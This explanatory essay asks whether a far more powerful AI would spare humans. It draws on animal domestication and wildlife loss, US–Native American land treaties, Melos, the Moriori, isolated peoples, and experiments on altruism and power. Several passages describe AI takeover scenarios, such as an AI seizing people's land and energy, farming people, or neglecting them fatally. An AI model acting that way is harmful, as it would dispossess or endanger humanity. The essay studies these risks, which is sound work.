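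Even so, people have bred some dogs in ways that harm them. Buyers are fond of their French bulldogs, but the flat face and large eyes that appeal to them also make many of the dogs ill. Many struggle to breathe, and most mothers need a Caesarean because the puppies' heads are too big. The breed still topped the American Kennel Club's popularity rankings from 2022 to 2024.

An owner can also stop caring, lose her job or move to a building that doesn't allow dogs. The ASPCA, an American animal welfare charity, estimates that about 5.8 million dogs and cats entered shelters in 2024. Shelters killed about 600,000, some of them too sick to treat, down from an estimated 2.6 million in 2011. The number fell because people adopted, neutered and rehomed animals that could do nothing for them.

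Even a kind owner decides whether her dog breeds, where it goes and when it dies. A stronger party's care can give a weaker one a good life without giving it any control over that life.

### Wild animals

Most wild animals neither work for people nor live with them, so their fate depends largely on whether people want the same land and water. Lior Greenspoon, Ron Milo and colleagues estimated the total weight of the world's mammals since 1850. The figures below, in millions of tonnes, come from the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025).

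| Mammals | 1850 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Wild, on land | About 70 | 20 |
| Wild, at sea | 130 | 40 |
| Humans and domesticated animals | 200 | 1,100 |

The early figures are rough because no one measured the weight of wild mammals in 1850. Nature Asia's summary of the same research reports only that wild mammals declined by more than half. Either way, wild animals fell from about half of the total to roughly 5%.

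The decline in wild animals began long before industry. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* used the genomes of 139 surviving large species to estimate their past population sizes. Their total biomass fell by 92–95% over the past 50,000 years, and the spread of humans explains the timing better than changes in climate do. People with spears and fire could already greatly reduce the populations of much larger animals.

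Hunting still threatens 301 land mammal species, according to *Bushmeat hunting and extinction risk to the world's mammals*. But much of the damage comes from people who don't intend to harm the animals. Livestock farming occupies 26% of the world's land, and a third of all cropland grows animal feed, according to *Uncoupling Meat From Animal Slaughter and Its Impacts on Human-Animal Relationships*. Pasture covers 70% of the deforested part of the Amazon. A rancher who clears forest there gains nothing when the monkeys in it die, but he would have to give up the pasture to save them.

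Legal protection can help wild animals. *Reconstructing the degree of mammal defaunation throughout the Caatinga* compared the larger mammals now living at 73 sites in a dry forest region of Brazil with those that could once have lived there. It added up the body weights of the species at each site and found that the total had fallen by an average of 77%. The sites with the most left were in protected areas, though this may be partly because governments tend to create parks where wildlife remains.

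Whales have also gained from protection. An international ban on commercial whaling took effect in 1986, and many populations have partly recovered, although a few countries went on hunting. By the time the ban began, petroleum and vegetable oils had replaced whale oil in lamps, soap and margarine, and few large whales were left to catch, so the ban cost most countries little. People's declining need for animals helped whales but harmed farm horses, because people had needed the horses alive and working but the whales dead. An AI's dependence on humans would likewise protect them only if it needed them alive and reasonably well.

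Species whose numbers recover may lose some of their protection. Strict laws against killing wolves helped Europe's wolf population grow by over 50% in a decade, to more than 21,000 in 2022. As wolves spread, they killed more sheep, and in 2025 the European Union made it easier for member countries to allow hunting. In the United States, the government compensates farmers who can prove that a wolf killed their livestock, and it may also kill the wolves, according to the campaign page *Remove Section 12006 and Rep. Gosar's Amendment # 16 from Farm Bill*.

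### Pests

A pest is an animal that causes more trouble than people are willing to tolerate. Most rat poisons stop blood from clotting, so a poisoned rat usually takes several days to die of internal bleeding. A mouse on a glue trap may struggle for hours before it dies of exhaustion or someone kills it.

Few laws restrict how people treat pests. England's main animal welfare law covers a wild rat only while a person has it under control, so a householder has duties toward a rat in a cage trap that she did not have when it was loose under her floor. England has also banned the public from using glue traps, although professional pest controllers can apply for a license. Many American states exempt pest control from their cruelty laws.

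When people adopt gentler methods of pest control, they often do so for the sake of other animals. In 2024 New York's city council approved a trial of rat contraceptives and named the law after Flaco, an escaped zoo owl who had died with rat poison in his body. New Zealand plans to eliminate rats, stoats and possums by 2050 because they eat its native birds, and many people who set traps there do so because they care about wildlife. An AI that cared about many kinds of beings might similarly sacrifice some humans for the sake of others, or for something else it valued.

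### Animals that people cooperate with

A few wild animals do something close to trading with people. In parts of Africa, a small bird called the greater honeyguide leads people to wild bees' nests. They smoke out the bees, open the nest and take the honey. The bird then eats the wax, which it would have trouble reaching alone. Honey hunters in northern Mozambique attract the birds with a trill followed by a grunt. In 2016, the biologist Claire Spottiswoode and colleagues found that the chance of being led to a nest was 54% with this call and 16% with other sounds.

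At Laguna, in southern Brazil, wild dolphins drive shoals of mullet toward fishers standing in shallow water. The fishers throw their nets when the dolphins dive suddenly. The fishers catch more fish this way, and the nets break up the shoal, which makes it easier for the dolphins to pick off single fish. Dolphins that hunt with people seem to survive better than those that don't.

Neither exchange needs affection or much language. Each side does something the other can't, and either can leave. They also want slightly different things, or there is enough for both. These conditions do not guarantee equal treatment. Some Hadza honey hunters in Tanzania bury or burn the leftover wax, which keeps the honeyguide hungry and willing to lead them to another nest.

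These partnerships can end without anyone turning against the animals. Where people now buy sugar or keep bees, they have mostly stopped following honeyguides, and the birds have become less likely to guide. Falling mullet stocks could end the partnership at Laguna too, because the fishers and dolphins would then gain little by working together.

Honeybees live under much closer human control, but they have some leverage. They can sting, and a colony in a bad hive may leave. Beekeepers therefore provide dry hives with room to grow and make sure the bees have enough honey or sugar for the winter. Some also make it harder for the bees to leave by clipping the queen's wings so that she cannot fly far with a swarm.

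Being useful and loved has not always saved working dogs. The American military used about 4,000 dogs in Vietnam, many of them to guard bases or warn patrols of ambushes. When the troops went home, the military treated the dogs as surplus equipment. It put many down or gave them to the South Vietnamese army, and only about 200 returned. Their handlers had often loved them and owed them their lives, but the handlers did not make the decision. Congress did not pass a law letting people adopt retired military dogs until 2000. If an AI system were made up of many parts or copies, it would likewise matter whether the ones that cared about people were in charge.

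### What it costs to treat farm animals better

Laws and company promises about cages give some idea of how much people will pay for the welfare of animals they don't know. In 2018 the charity Compassion in World Farming launched a campaign to end caged farming in the EU, and almost 1.4 million people signed its petition. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, promised in 2021 to put forward a ban by the end of 2023, then missed the deadline.

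On November 25, 2026, an EU court ruled that the Commission had to publish a new timetable, but did not order it to propose a ban on cages, as the European Institute for Animal Law & Policy's *EU Court Orders European Commission to Clarify Its Intentions on Cage-Free Reform* (2026) points out. The Commission has to explain its plans only while it still intends to act. In July, it had said it would propose new rules for chickens by the end of 2026 and for pigs by July 2027, leaving out ducks and rabbits, according to Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after “historic victory”* (2026).

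FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026) describes a leaked draft of EU rules for hens, which the Commission was expected to present on December 9. About 135 million hens, just over a third of the EU's flock, lived in cages in 2025. Existing farms would have 12 years to convert, so some hens could still be in cages in 2040. The draft would also end the routine killing of newly hatched male chicks. The egg industry kills about 330 million of them a year because they will never lay eggs.

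The Commission estimates that the two changes together would add about 0.3 euro cents to the cost of producing an egg, or 60 cents a year for someone who eats 200 eggs. Yet caged farming could continue for more than twenty years after the campaign began, even though over a million people asked for a ban. Farmers, who have to pay for new barns up front, can lobby to delay the change, and hens have no way to oppose them.

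American reformers have moved faster in some states. In 2018, 63% of California's voters backed Proposition 12, according to Humane World for Animals' *In win for animals, the Save Our Bacon Act is excluded*. Proposition 12 bans the sale of eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in very cramped conditions, even if the farm is in another state. The law also gave some farmers a financial reason to defend it. In *‘If the wrong bill passes, I could lose my market’*, Moynihan (2026) interviewed a Missouri farmer who earns about 5% more for the pigs he sells in California than for his other pigs.

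In April 2026 the House of Representatives passed a farm bill that would have canceled California's pork rules. SEJ's *Congress Forges Compromise To Get Farm Bill Near Finish Line* (2026) reports that committee leaders from both parties dropped this provision from the compromise version they released on December 6. As of December 8, Congress had not yet passed the bill.

Hundreds of food companies have promised to stop using eggs from caged hens. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of animal welfare groups, reported in 2025 that companies had met 92% of the pledges due by the end of 2024. Campaigners watch the companies and can embarrass those that fall behind, so the companies have something to lose. Some still miss their targets. Walmart, America's largest grocer, set a goal in 2016 of selling only cage-free eggs by 2025, but later admitted that it would miss it.

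Cage-free hens can move around and spread their wings, but most still live in crowded barns and go to slaughter young. Reformers have won changes that add little cost, while the number of animals people raise and kill keeps growing. If an AI cared about people only as much as the average shopper cares about hens, people could expect slow improvements that required few of the AI's resources.

### How far the comparison applies to AI

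The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for the problem of keeping control over something more intelligent than humans, because the survival of gorillas now depends on what humans do. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has said that people who want to know what life is like when you are not the most intelligent species should ask a chicken.

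Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also uses the comparison. Rise for Animals' *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?* (2026) quotes him describing an AI that takes the resources people need and makes the world unlivable for them, then tells them "Sorry, it's nothing personal". One of his interviewers compared this to how she poisons the ants in her kitchen without hating them.

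Rise for Animals, which campaigns against animal experiments, adds that AI might farm people. This seems much less likely than neglect. Humans evolved to eat meat, and most still enjoy it, but an AI would have no such appetite. It might keep people for their work while it still needed them, and because they could not leave, it might treat them as badly as farmers treat hens in crowded henhouses. Once the AI could do the same work with fewer resources, it would have no reason to farm people, just as a trucking company has no reason to breed horses.

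Wild animals are the closer comparison, because an AI could want people's land and energy without wanting anything from their bodies. The whales' partial recovery is a reason for some optimism, since it depended on people no longer wanting what whales had. Forest animals whose land became pasture have fared worse. Whether an AI would treat people more like the whales or the forest animals depends partly on how much it cared about people and partly on how much it would have to give up to spare them.

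Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that humans and other animals want to survive and dominate because evolution gave them those drives, and that AI has not evolved in the same way. This is a fair objection to the idea that an intelligent machine would enjoy ruling people. But a rancher who clears Amazon forest for pasture doesn't want to dominate the monkeys there, and an AI could likewise have goals that require land without wanting power for its own sake.

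People have one great advantage over gorillas, because they are designing the stronger party. No animal had a say in what humans would care about. People have bred other species to suit themselves, turning wolves into sheepdogs, but those species were weaker than people. Designing an AI helps only if its designers can make it care about what they intend, and Soares thinks they don't yet know how to make it care about people at all. Rise for Animals worries that AI will learn from human writing that intelligence entitles the strong to use the weak. It could also learn the opposite, because the same writing contains the arguments people used to win cage bans.

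People can also talk. Grace argues that ants could do a good deal for humans if the two could make agreements. Honeyguides manage a useful exchange with a handful of calls, so a party that could explain what it wanted and promise something in return might do much better. But talking doesn't help a party that has nothing to trade. A monkey that could talk still couldn't pay the rancher for his pasture, and a talking chicken would have little to offer a farmer who wanted to sell its meat.

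If a chicken could talk, it could ask not to be killed, and many people would find that hard to ignore. The campaigners who took the Commission to court had to act for animals that could not sue, while people can organize, vote and go to court for themselves. These abilities are useful as long as the stronger side listens to pleas or obeys courts. Humans' treatment of animals can't show whether a stronger side would do so, but the history of weaker human societies can, because they could talk, trade and sign treaties with the societies that conquered them.

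## How powerful societies have treated much weaker ones

Some peoples have dealt with the same neighbor before and after it became much stronger than they were. These cases come closest to testing whether restraint depends on the balance of power. The best documented case is the United States' dealings with the Native American tribes whose land it acquired.

### Buying land or fighting for it

*Raid or Trade?*, by the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney (1994), asks why the United States at first mostly bought land from tribes and later mostly fought them for it. In their model, each side compares what it could expect from war with what it could get by bargaining. Whether a deal is possible depends on the costs of fighting and negotiating and on how much each side values the land (Benson 2006, *Intertribal Conflict on the Great Plains*). If both value it equally, a deal can benefit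 both as long as war would cost them more in total than negotiating.

Suppose a valley is worth 100 to a tribe and 100 to the United States, and each would lose 5 by negotiating. Early on, the United States has a 60% chance of winning a war in which each side would lose 30 whoever wins, so it can expect a net gain of 30 from fighting and the tribe can expect 10. Later, the United States has a 95% chance of winning and would lose only 10 by fighting.

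| | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| What the United States can expect from war | 30 | 85 |
| What the tribe can expect from war | 10 | −25 |
| Most the United States would pay for the valley | 65 | 10 |
| Least the tribe would accept | 15 | Nothing |

An opponent's greater strength makes the terms worse for the tribe, but it doesn't by itself cause a war. In the later case, peace would still save the two sides 40, so bargaining fails only if negotiating costs them more than that. Anderson and McChesney thought negotiating often did cost more on the Great Plains. Eastern tribes farmed land that their neighbors recognized as theirs, according to The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West*, while many Plains tribes followed the bison and had less clearly defined claims. Some Plains tribes also had no leader who could commit everyone to a deal.

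The other change was the standing army. Settlers who had to fight for land themselves, or rely on a local militia, had good reason to look for a peaceful solution, but a standing army let them pass the cost of fighting to taxpayers. It also created "a class of professional soldiers whose personal welfare increases with warfare", as Anderson and McChesney write in a passage quoted in the Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*.

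Their data fit this account. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reports that treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the Civil War the number of battles rose sharply while treaties ceased. The end of treaties is weaker evidence than it seems, because Congress ended treaty-making by law in 1871.

The army's size may also matter less than the model suggests. *European Recessions and Native American Conflict* (Del Angel, Hess and Weidenmier, 2022) found that army size had no significant effect on fighting in the West between 1869 and 1890. Immigration combined with access to railroads raised the probability of conflict by about 46%. The United States had a standing army throughout those years, so the study can't show what difference having one made. But it suggests that war depended on the demand for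 land as well as the means of taking it.

### What the treaties were worth

The law professor Eric Kades argues in *The Dark Side of Efficiency* (2000) that "raid or trade" is a false choice, because officials mixed payment with bluffs, fraud and threats to get Indian land. On his account, they used whatever combination was cheapest. George Washington advised Congress in 1783 that an Indian war could win nothing but the soil, which "can be had by purchase at less expense". He had reason to fear the expense of war, since King Philip's War in the 1670s had damaged or destroyed more than half the towns in Plymouth Colony and killed one in twelve of its men.

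In Kades's illustration, peace is worth 10 to the two sides together. If only the United States bargains hard, it gets 9 of the 10, and if only the tribe does, the tribe gets 7. If both bargain hard, they fight, and the United States ends up with 2 and the tribe with nothing. Each side therefore gains by convincing the other that it won't back down. American negotiators tried to do this by impressing tribes with American weapons and numbers.

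The government also kept its citizens from bidding against each other for tribal land. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court upheld the rule that only the government could acquire land from the tribes, so a tribe surrounded by thousands of settlers who wanted its land could sell to just one buyer.

Refusing to sell land also became less attractive. As farmers cleared the nearby forests, deer and other game disappeared, so the land a tribe kept could feed fewer people. This lowered the tribe's disagreement point (what it would have if it made no deal), even if nobody threatened it.

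*US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (Spirling 2014) compares the wording of about 600 treaties and similar agreements from 1784 to 1911 and places each on a scale according to how harsh its terms were for the tribe. The terms became harsher in the 1820s, when treaties still far outnumbered battles. The 1871 law that ended treaty-making with tribes made little difference to them. The peaceful decades therefore owed less to restraint than the number of battles suggests, because the United States was getting more land on better terms without having to fight for it.

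The Sioux are a partial exception, because they won a war and got a good treaty. In the 1860s they fought to close the Bozeman Trail, a settler route across their land, and in 1868 the government agreed to close it. Del Angel and colleagues note that the army could give up the trail partly because new railroads had made it unnecessary. Then miners found gold in the Black Hills, inside the territory the treaty protected. The Sioux destroyed George Custer's force at the Little Bighorn in 1876, but they lost the hills the following year. As in other commitment problems, the stronger side kept its promise until it had a good reason to break it. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million in compensation, which the Sioux have refused because they want the land.

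### The fur trade around the Great Lakes

Richard White's history *The Middle Ground* (1991) describes an earlier and more equal relationship. From about 1650, French traders and officials lived among Algonquian-speaking peoples around the Great Lakes. The French wanted beaver pelts, and allies against the British and the Iroquois. The Algonquians wanted cloth, kettles, guns and help in settling disputes among themselves. *What Is the Middle Ground, Anyway?* (Deloria, 2018) quotes White's description of a place where whites "could neither dictate to Indians nor ignore them".

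The French and the Algonquians disagreed about what trade was for. French merchants wanted a profit, while Algonquian hunters expected an ally to be generous, even when furs were selling badly in Paris. After a murder, French law called for the killer's death, but Algonquian custom allowed his relatives to make up for it with gifts or captives. The two sides improvised by appealing to what each took, often wrongly, to be the other's values, a process White calls creative misunderstanding. It worked for generations without shared values because both sides needed it to work.

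In 1760 the British conquered French Canada, and tribes that had played the two empires against each other now had only one to deal with. Jeffery Amherst, the British commander, saw no further need to buy their friendship, so he cut back on gifts and restricted their gunpowder. In 1763 the tribes captured most of the British forts in the region. Kades writes that they killed about 2,000 settlers and traders, though one of his sources gives that figure for people killed or captured. The British restored the gifts and barred settlers from the land west of the Appalachians. Amherst had been wrong to act as if he no longer needed the tribes or had to fear them.

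After the War of 1812, Britain stopped supporting the tribes against the United States, and the newcomers were mostly farmers. Farmers gained land when the hunters left, whereas fur traders lost their suppliers. Kades suggests that this difference also helps explain why the French had generally got on better with Native Americans than the British had. White writes that the middle ground finally collapsed when Indians "ceased to have the power to force whites" onto it. By then most whites also had little use for what the hunters supplied, so we can't tell from this case whether the loss of power or the loss of trade mattered more.

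Benson finds that the Plains tribes, like Europeans, shifted between trading and raiding. Horses and guns reached some tribes long before others, which made it easier for the tribes that got them first to fight and more worthwhile to control hunting grounds.

### Melos and the Chatham Islands

A much stronger party sometimes arrives suddenly. In 416 BC Athens sent a fleet to Melos, a small island that had tried to stay out of the war between Athens and Sparta, and demanded that it submit and pay tribute. The Greek historian Thucydides presents the negotiations as a dialogue, much of which he probably composed himself. The Athenians refuse to discuss justice, which they say matters only between equals in power, so the Melians have to appeal to Athens's interests.

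The Melians warn that Athens may fall one day and need mercy, that attacking a neutral island will turn other neutrals into enemies, and that Sparta will come to help Melos. The Athenians reply that they will take their chances, that sparing Melos would make them look weak to the cities they already rule, and that Sparta won't risk a sea voyage. Sparta didn't come, and when Melos surrendered after a siege, the Athenians killed the men they captured and enslaved the women and children.

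The Melians' warning turned out to be reasonable. Athens lost the war twelve years later, and according to the historian Xenophon, its citizens feared they would suffer what they had done to Melos. Some of Sparta's allies wanted to destroy Athens, but Sparta refused, citing what Athens had done for Greece in the wars against Persia. Sparta may also have wanted Athens as a check on Thebes, an ally that was becoming a rival. The risk of losing its power later had not been enough to restrain Athens.

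The Moriori lived on the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometers east of New Zealand. A law they traced to an ancestor named Nunuku forbade killing and required men to stop fighting at first blood. In late 1835 about 900 Māori from two tribes, armed with guns, clubs and axes, arrived on a ship they had seized. The Moriori, who numbered about 1,700, met to decide what to do. Some younger men wanted to fight, but the elders insisted on keeping Nunuku's law. The invaders killed perhaps 300 people and enslaved the rest. By 1862 only about 100 Moriori remained.

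The Moriori could not have relied on reciprocity, because the Māori invaders wanted their land and could take it without Moriori cooperation. Similarity did not protect them either, though both peoples descended from the same Polynesian settlers and spoke related languages. The invaders also knew what it was like to be the weaker side, since tribes with more muskets had driven them from their own homes. Matthew Barnett hopes that AIs will protect the weak because each AI could one day be overtaken, but that risk did not lead the Athenians or these Māori to do so.

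It is hard to say whether fighting would have saved the Moriori. They outnumbered the invaders, but they had no guns and little experience of war.

### Isolated peoples

Some of the weakest peoples in the world still have their land. North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, belongs to India and is home to perhaps 50 to 200 people who reject outsiders. Indian law has restricted access to the island since 1956. Officials brought gifts for several decades, then largely stopped trying to make contact in the 1990s. In 2018 the islanders killed an American missionary who had landed illegally. The police arrested the fishermen who had taken him there and left the islanders alone.

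Indian law protects the Sentinelese from outsiders, and the law reflects a belief that contact would harm them, as it harmed their neighbors. After the British set up a prison colony in the Andaman Islands in 1858, disease and violence reduced the Great Andamanese from several thousand people to a few dozen. Fear of the Sentinelese's arrows can't explain India's restraint, since India could easily take their island, and no rival power protects them.

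But India also gives up little by showing restraint, because few people want a small island with no natural harbor. The same 1956 regulation covers the Shompen, a few hundred hunter-gatherers on Great Nicobar, which lies close to one of the world's busiest shipping routes. In 2022 the government approved a port, an airport and a town there. The government says the project won't displace the Shompen, but critics fear that thousands of newcomers will bring disease.

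Brazil offers a harder test because ranchers, loggers and miners all want land in the Amazon. Since 1987, its policy has been to avoid contact with isolated groups and protect their territory. In the state of Rondônia, ranchers and miners had killed all but one man of one such group. Outsiders called him the Man of the Hole, after the pits he dug. Officials first encountered him in 1996, and Brazil later closed about 80 square kilometers of forest to development to protect him. He never spoke to the officials and once shot one of them with an arrow. He lived in the protected forest until he died in 2022.

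Ranchers would have paid for that forest, and he had nothing to give in return. Law and conscience are the only plausible explanations for his protection. They didn't save the rest of his people, however, and they still fail when the government doesn't enforce the law. Around 2022, thousands of illegal gold miners were working in Yanomami territory, where at least one isolated group also lives. A 2006 law in Peru created reserves for isolated peoples, but it lets companies extract resources there when the government decides the country needs them.

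### Small states and former colonies

Liechtenstein, which has about 40,000 people, abolished its army in 1868 and has survived two world wars between much larger neighbors. It had little that they wanted, and neither Switzerland nor Austria would have liked the other to take it. Small independent states can also be useful to larger ones, for example as places to bank. But stronger neighbors sometimes still press their advantage. In 1962 France objected that its citizens were avoiding tax by living in Monaco, and set up customs posts on the border. The following year Monaco agreed to let France tax many of the French citizens living there.

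International law now forbids conquest, and since 1945 states have rarely absorbed a whole country by force. How well the rule protects a small state still depends on what other strong states want. When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, a US-led coalition that did not want Iraq to control Kuwait's oil drove it out within seven months. When Indonesia invaded East Timor in 1975, the United Nations condemned that invasion too. But rivalry among strong states, which had helped the tribes of the Great Lakes, hurt the East Timorese, because the United States valued Indonesia as an ally against communism and continued to arm it. The occupation lasted 24 years and caused at least 100,000 deaths.

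Decolonization looks more encouraging, because dozens of weaker peoples gained independence from countries that still had better armies. This happened partly because many people in Britain and France had come to think empire was wrong, and reports of torture turned French opinion against the war in Algeria. The United States and the Soviet Union also pressured the old empires, partly to win friends among the new states.

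Colonies had leverage, however. Perhaps 150,000 Britons lived in India among more than 300 million Indians, and they relied on Indian soldiers, clerks and taxpayers to govern. Mohandas Gandhi urged Indians to stop cooperating. After the Second World War, Britain was deeply in debt and could no longer count on the Indian army and navy to enforce its rule, and it left in 1947. In the United States and Australia, by contrast, settlers came to greatly outnumber the original inhabitants, could run the economy without them, and never left. This difference fits Mohseni's view of how much independence matters.

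### How far the record applies to AI

These cases can show what is possible, but we can't use them to estimate how likely an AI would be to spare people, because they aren't a random sample. Historians write more about conquests than about peaceful borders, and some conquered peoples left no record. The strong and weak sides also differed in many ways besides strength.

Disease makes the American case especially hard to interpret. Kades cites an estimate that the Native population of New England fell from 70,000 in 1600 to fewer than 12,000 by 1675. He puts direct killings by Europeans across North America at far fewer than 100,000, while the lowest estimates of the Native population before contact are about a million. Epidemics did much of the damage that would otherwise have required armies, though war and hunger made the epidemics deadlier. Without the epidemics, the tribes would have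 been stronger for longer and might have kept much more of their land. An AI's rise would not necessarily bring anything similar, although pollution or heat from its industry could weaken people without any intent to harm them.

The gap in power was also small compared with what people might face from AI. American settlers could be shot, and Plains tribes soon learned to use horses and rifles as well as the army did. People may be unable to copy an AI's advantages. But the United States often could not control its own citizens. According to *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights*, the federal government ordered the army to remove settlers from land promised to tribes by treaty, but more kept coming. An AI that wanted to keep a promise might control its copies more easily.

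Human conquerors could be more dangerous than an AI because they could hate their victims, want revenge or enjoy victory, but they could also be more merciful because they could feel pity and shame. An AI might feel none of these emotions, which would probably not help the weak. Kades explains how the tribes lost most of their land without assuming that anyone hated them. The United States wanted the land and got it as cheaply as it could, and an AI could do the same. But that kind of explanation doesn't work for the Man of the Hole, who had 80 square kilometers of forest because enough people thought it wrong to take it from him.

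## Human concern for those who cannot repay or retaliate

The Man of the Hole could not pay Brazil for his forest or punish anyone who took it. He was protected by the rule that people should leave others' lives and land alone, which probably arose among people who could repay and punish each other. If people keep following such rules when they expect nothing in return, norms that began in reciprocity can outlast it. An AI that had acquired similar norms might also keep them after it no longer needed anyone.

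The argument can fail in two ways. People who seem to help for nothing may be getting something in return, such as a good reputation. Or they may get nothing in return, but help so little that nobody would want to depend on it.

### How people come to value a rule for itself

A commuter who has internalized a norm of honesty buys a train ticket even when the inspectors are on strike. It is puzzling that evolution produced such people, because a commuter who paid only when inspectors were on duty would save money.

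Gintis (2003), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Altruism*, argued that norms that harm the individual can spread along with norms that help. In his model, a gene lets people absorb norms from their parents and from the wider society. The gene itself is slightly harmful, but carriers can pick up habits such as cleanliness and hard work, which help them more than the gene harms them. They can also pick up an altruistic norm, which helps their group but lowers their own chances of surviving and having children. People cannot easily absorb only the norms that benefit them, because they cannot readily tell which ones do.

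Let *s* be the fraction of fitness that the altruistic norm costs its followers. Let *g* be the strength of socialization outside the family, meaning the share of gene carriers who missed the norm at home but would take it up in a society where everyone else followed it. The altruistic norm can then last if

s < g.

People also copy neighbors who are doing better than they are, and selfish neighbors do better. If *m* is the strength of this tendency, the norm lasts only if

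m < (g − s) / (1 − g).

If *g* is 0.3, a norm that lowers its followers' fitness by 5% survives until *m* reaches about 0.36, while one that lowers it by 25% fails once *m* passes 0.07. Gintis suggests this is one reason no society has lasted long on the principle that people contribute what they can and take only what they need.

Gintis answers the objection that selfish people would do even better by faking the useful habits and skipping the ones that leave them worse off. He argues that people pursue what they want rather than calculate how many descendants they will leave, and that human culture changed too fast for genes to keep those wants up to date. People whose upbringing could reshape their wants therefore did better than people whose wants were fixed.

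Gintis also simulated 256 groups of 100 people, giving each group an altruistic norm that might help or harm it. The share of people who followed these norms rose from about a tenth to more than 85%, and every norm that harmed the group disappeared. But the surviving norms benefited the follower's own group, and nothing in the simulation rewarded kindness to outsiders.

Sergey Gavrilets and Peter Richerson (2017) let the strength of internalization vary in *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*. Each person in their model chooses whatever gives the highest value of

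(1 − η) × material payoff + η × v,

where *v* is the satisfaction of following the norm and counts only if she follows it. The weight η is 0 for someone who cares only about payoffs and 1 for someone who cares only about the norm. If *v* is 1 and cooperating costs her 0.6, she cooperates when η is above 0.375. If it costs her 3, η has to be above 0.75. Anyone with an η below 1 therefore has a price at which she gives up the norm.

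In their simulations, people who started out giving norms no weight evolved to value them under a wide range of conditions. This happened much more easily when groups encouraged members to punish free riders, probably because people who cooperate without calculating are seldom punished. Encouraging members only to take part had little effect. Most people ended up giving norms moderate weight, but in some conditions a few would sacrifice almost anything for their group. NIMBioS, the research institute where Gavrilets worked, gives suicide bombers as a possible modern example of such people, so a strongly internalized norm need not be kind.

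Partner choice is another route to such concern. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* points out that a hunter who depends on others to share their meat does well to pick companions who enjoy sharing. People who enjoy it then get more partners than people who share only under pressure.

All these routes need people who can punish each other or choose each other, at least while the norm is forming. *Cooperation, social norm internalization, and hierarchical societies* (Lozano, Gavrilets and Sánchez, 2020) examines what happens when some people become much stronger, by adding fights to its model. After each round of joint work, group members fought in pairs over their shares. The higher-ranked fighter won 90% of the time, and each win raised the winner's rank. When rank had no upper limit, about half the population stopped working and lived off the other half, and hardly anyone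 internalized the norm. When the model limited differences in rank, many people internalized it.

These simulated societies began with almost no internalization, so they show that a large gap in power can stop a norm from forming, but not that it destroys a norm people already hold. To learn whether it does, it helps to observe people who grew up with norms of fairness and were then given all the power.

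### Giving when the other person cannot respond

In the dictator game, an experimenter gives one player some money and lets her decide how much to pass to a stranger, who has to accept whatever he gets. A purely selfish player would pass nothing. Christoph Engel combined the results of more than a hundred papers in 2011 and found that the average gift was about 28% of the money. Roughly a third of players gave nothing, and about one in six gave half. (The AI models that Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, tested mostly split the money evenly.)

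But the usual rules of the dictator game allow only giving, so the most selfish choice is to give nothing. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, gave both players in each pair $5 and the dictator another $5 that she could share. In some versions she could also take money from the other player. In the last version, both players first earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour.

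| What the dictator could do | Share who gave something | What the other player ended up with, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 71% | $6.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 35% | $5.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take up to $5 | 10% | $2.52 |
| The same, with earned money | 6% | $4.00 |

Adding the option to take a single dollar halved the share of dictators who gave anything. Nicholas Bardsley (2008) found a similar drop when dictators could give up to seven units of money or take up to two. Engel's analysis found no significant effect of taking options. A 2014 recheck by Zhang and Ortmann did find one but found Engel's other results robust, according to *Dictator games*, an entry in FORRT's catalog of replications.

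A powerful AI could take as well as give, so the lower rows of the table are closer to its position. In the third row, dictators left the stranger with only about half of what he had started with, though a purely selfish player would have left him nothing. The results were more encouraging in the last row, where both players had worked for their money. There, 66% of dictators neither gave nor took, and only 28% took anything. This matters because people living with a powerful AI would need its restraint more than its generosity, and people's reluctance to take what someone has earned seems to be stronger than their willingness to give.

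Many people are also fair only when they can see that a selfish choice would hurt someone. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang (2007) offered dictators a choice between $6 for themselves with $1 for a stranger, and $5 for each. About three-quarters chose the even split. In another version, dictators still knew that the first option paid them $6 and the second $5, but they had to click a button to learn what each option would pay the stranger. Clicking was free, yet 44% didn't do it. When the selfish choice really would leave the stranger with less, only about 37% of dictators chose the even split.

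*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed the result in a stricter version of the game, where even the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023) pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people across studies and also found the effect on average. It reported that 40% avoided learning how their choice would affect someone else, and that having the option to avoid this information lowered the share of altruistic choices by 15.6 percentage points. Some of the apparent concern for others in the standard game is therefore a wish not to look selfish, even to oneself.

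### Does power make people care less?

*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) reports two studies of whether power corrupts. Leaders decided how much money they and their followers received, and could enrich themselves by choosing an option that left the group as a whole with less. Among 478 participants, leaders with more followers or more discretion did this more often. In a second study, with 240 people, those who had scored as honest behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of having more power. Corruption was highest among powerful leaders with high testosterone, though 240 people is a small sample for testing the combined effect of power and testosterone.

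The wider claim that power makes people less able to see things from another's point of view has not replicated well. In a 2006 experiment, Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked students to write about a time when they had power over someone or when someone had power over them, and then to draw a capital E on their own foreheads. Students who had written about having power were almost three times as likely to draw the E so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to everyone else. Many Labs 3, a replication project, repeated the experiment with about 3,000 people and found almost no difference between the two groups.

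Research on wealth has also produced conflicting results. Some small studies found rich people less generous and less honest than poor people, but Martin Korndörfer and colleagues (2015) mostly found the opposite in large national surveys. Rich people can more easily afford to be generous, though, and wealth is only one kind of power.

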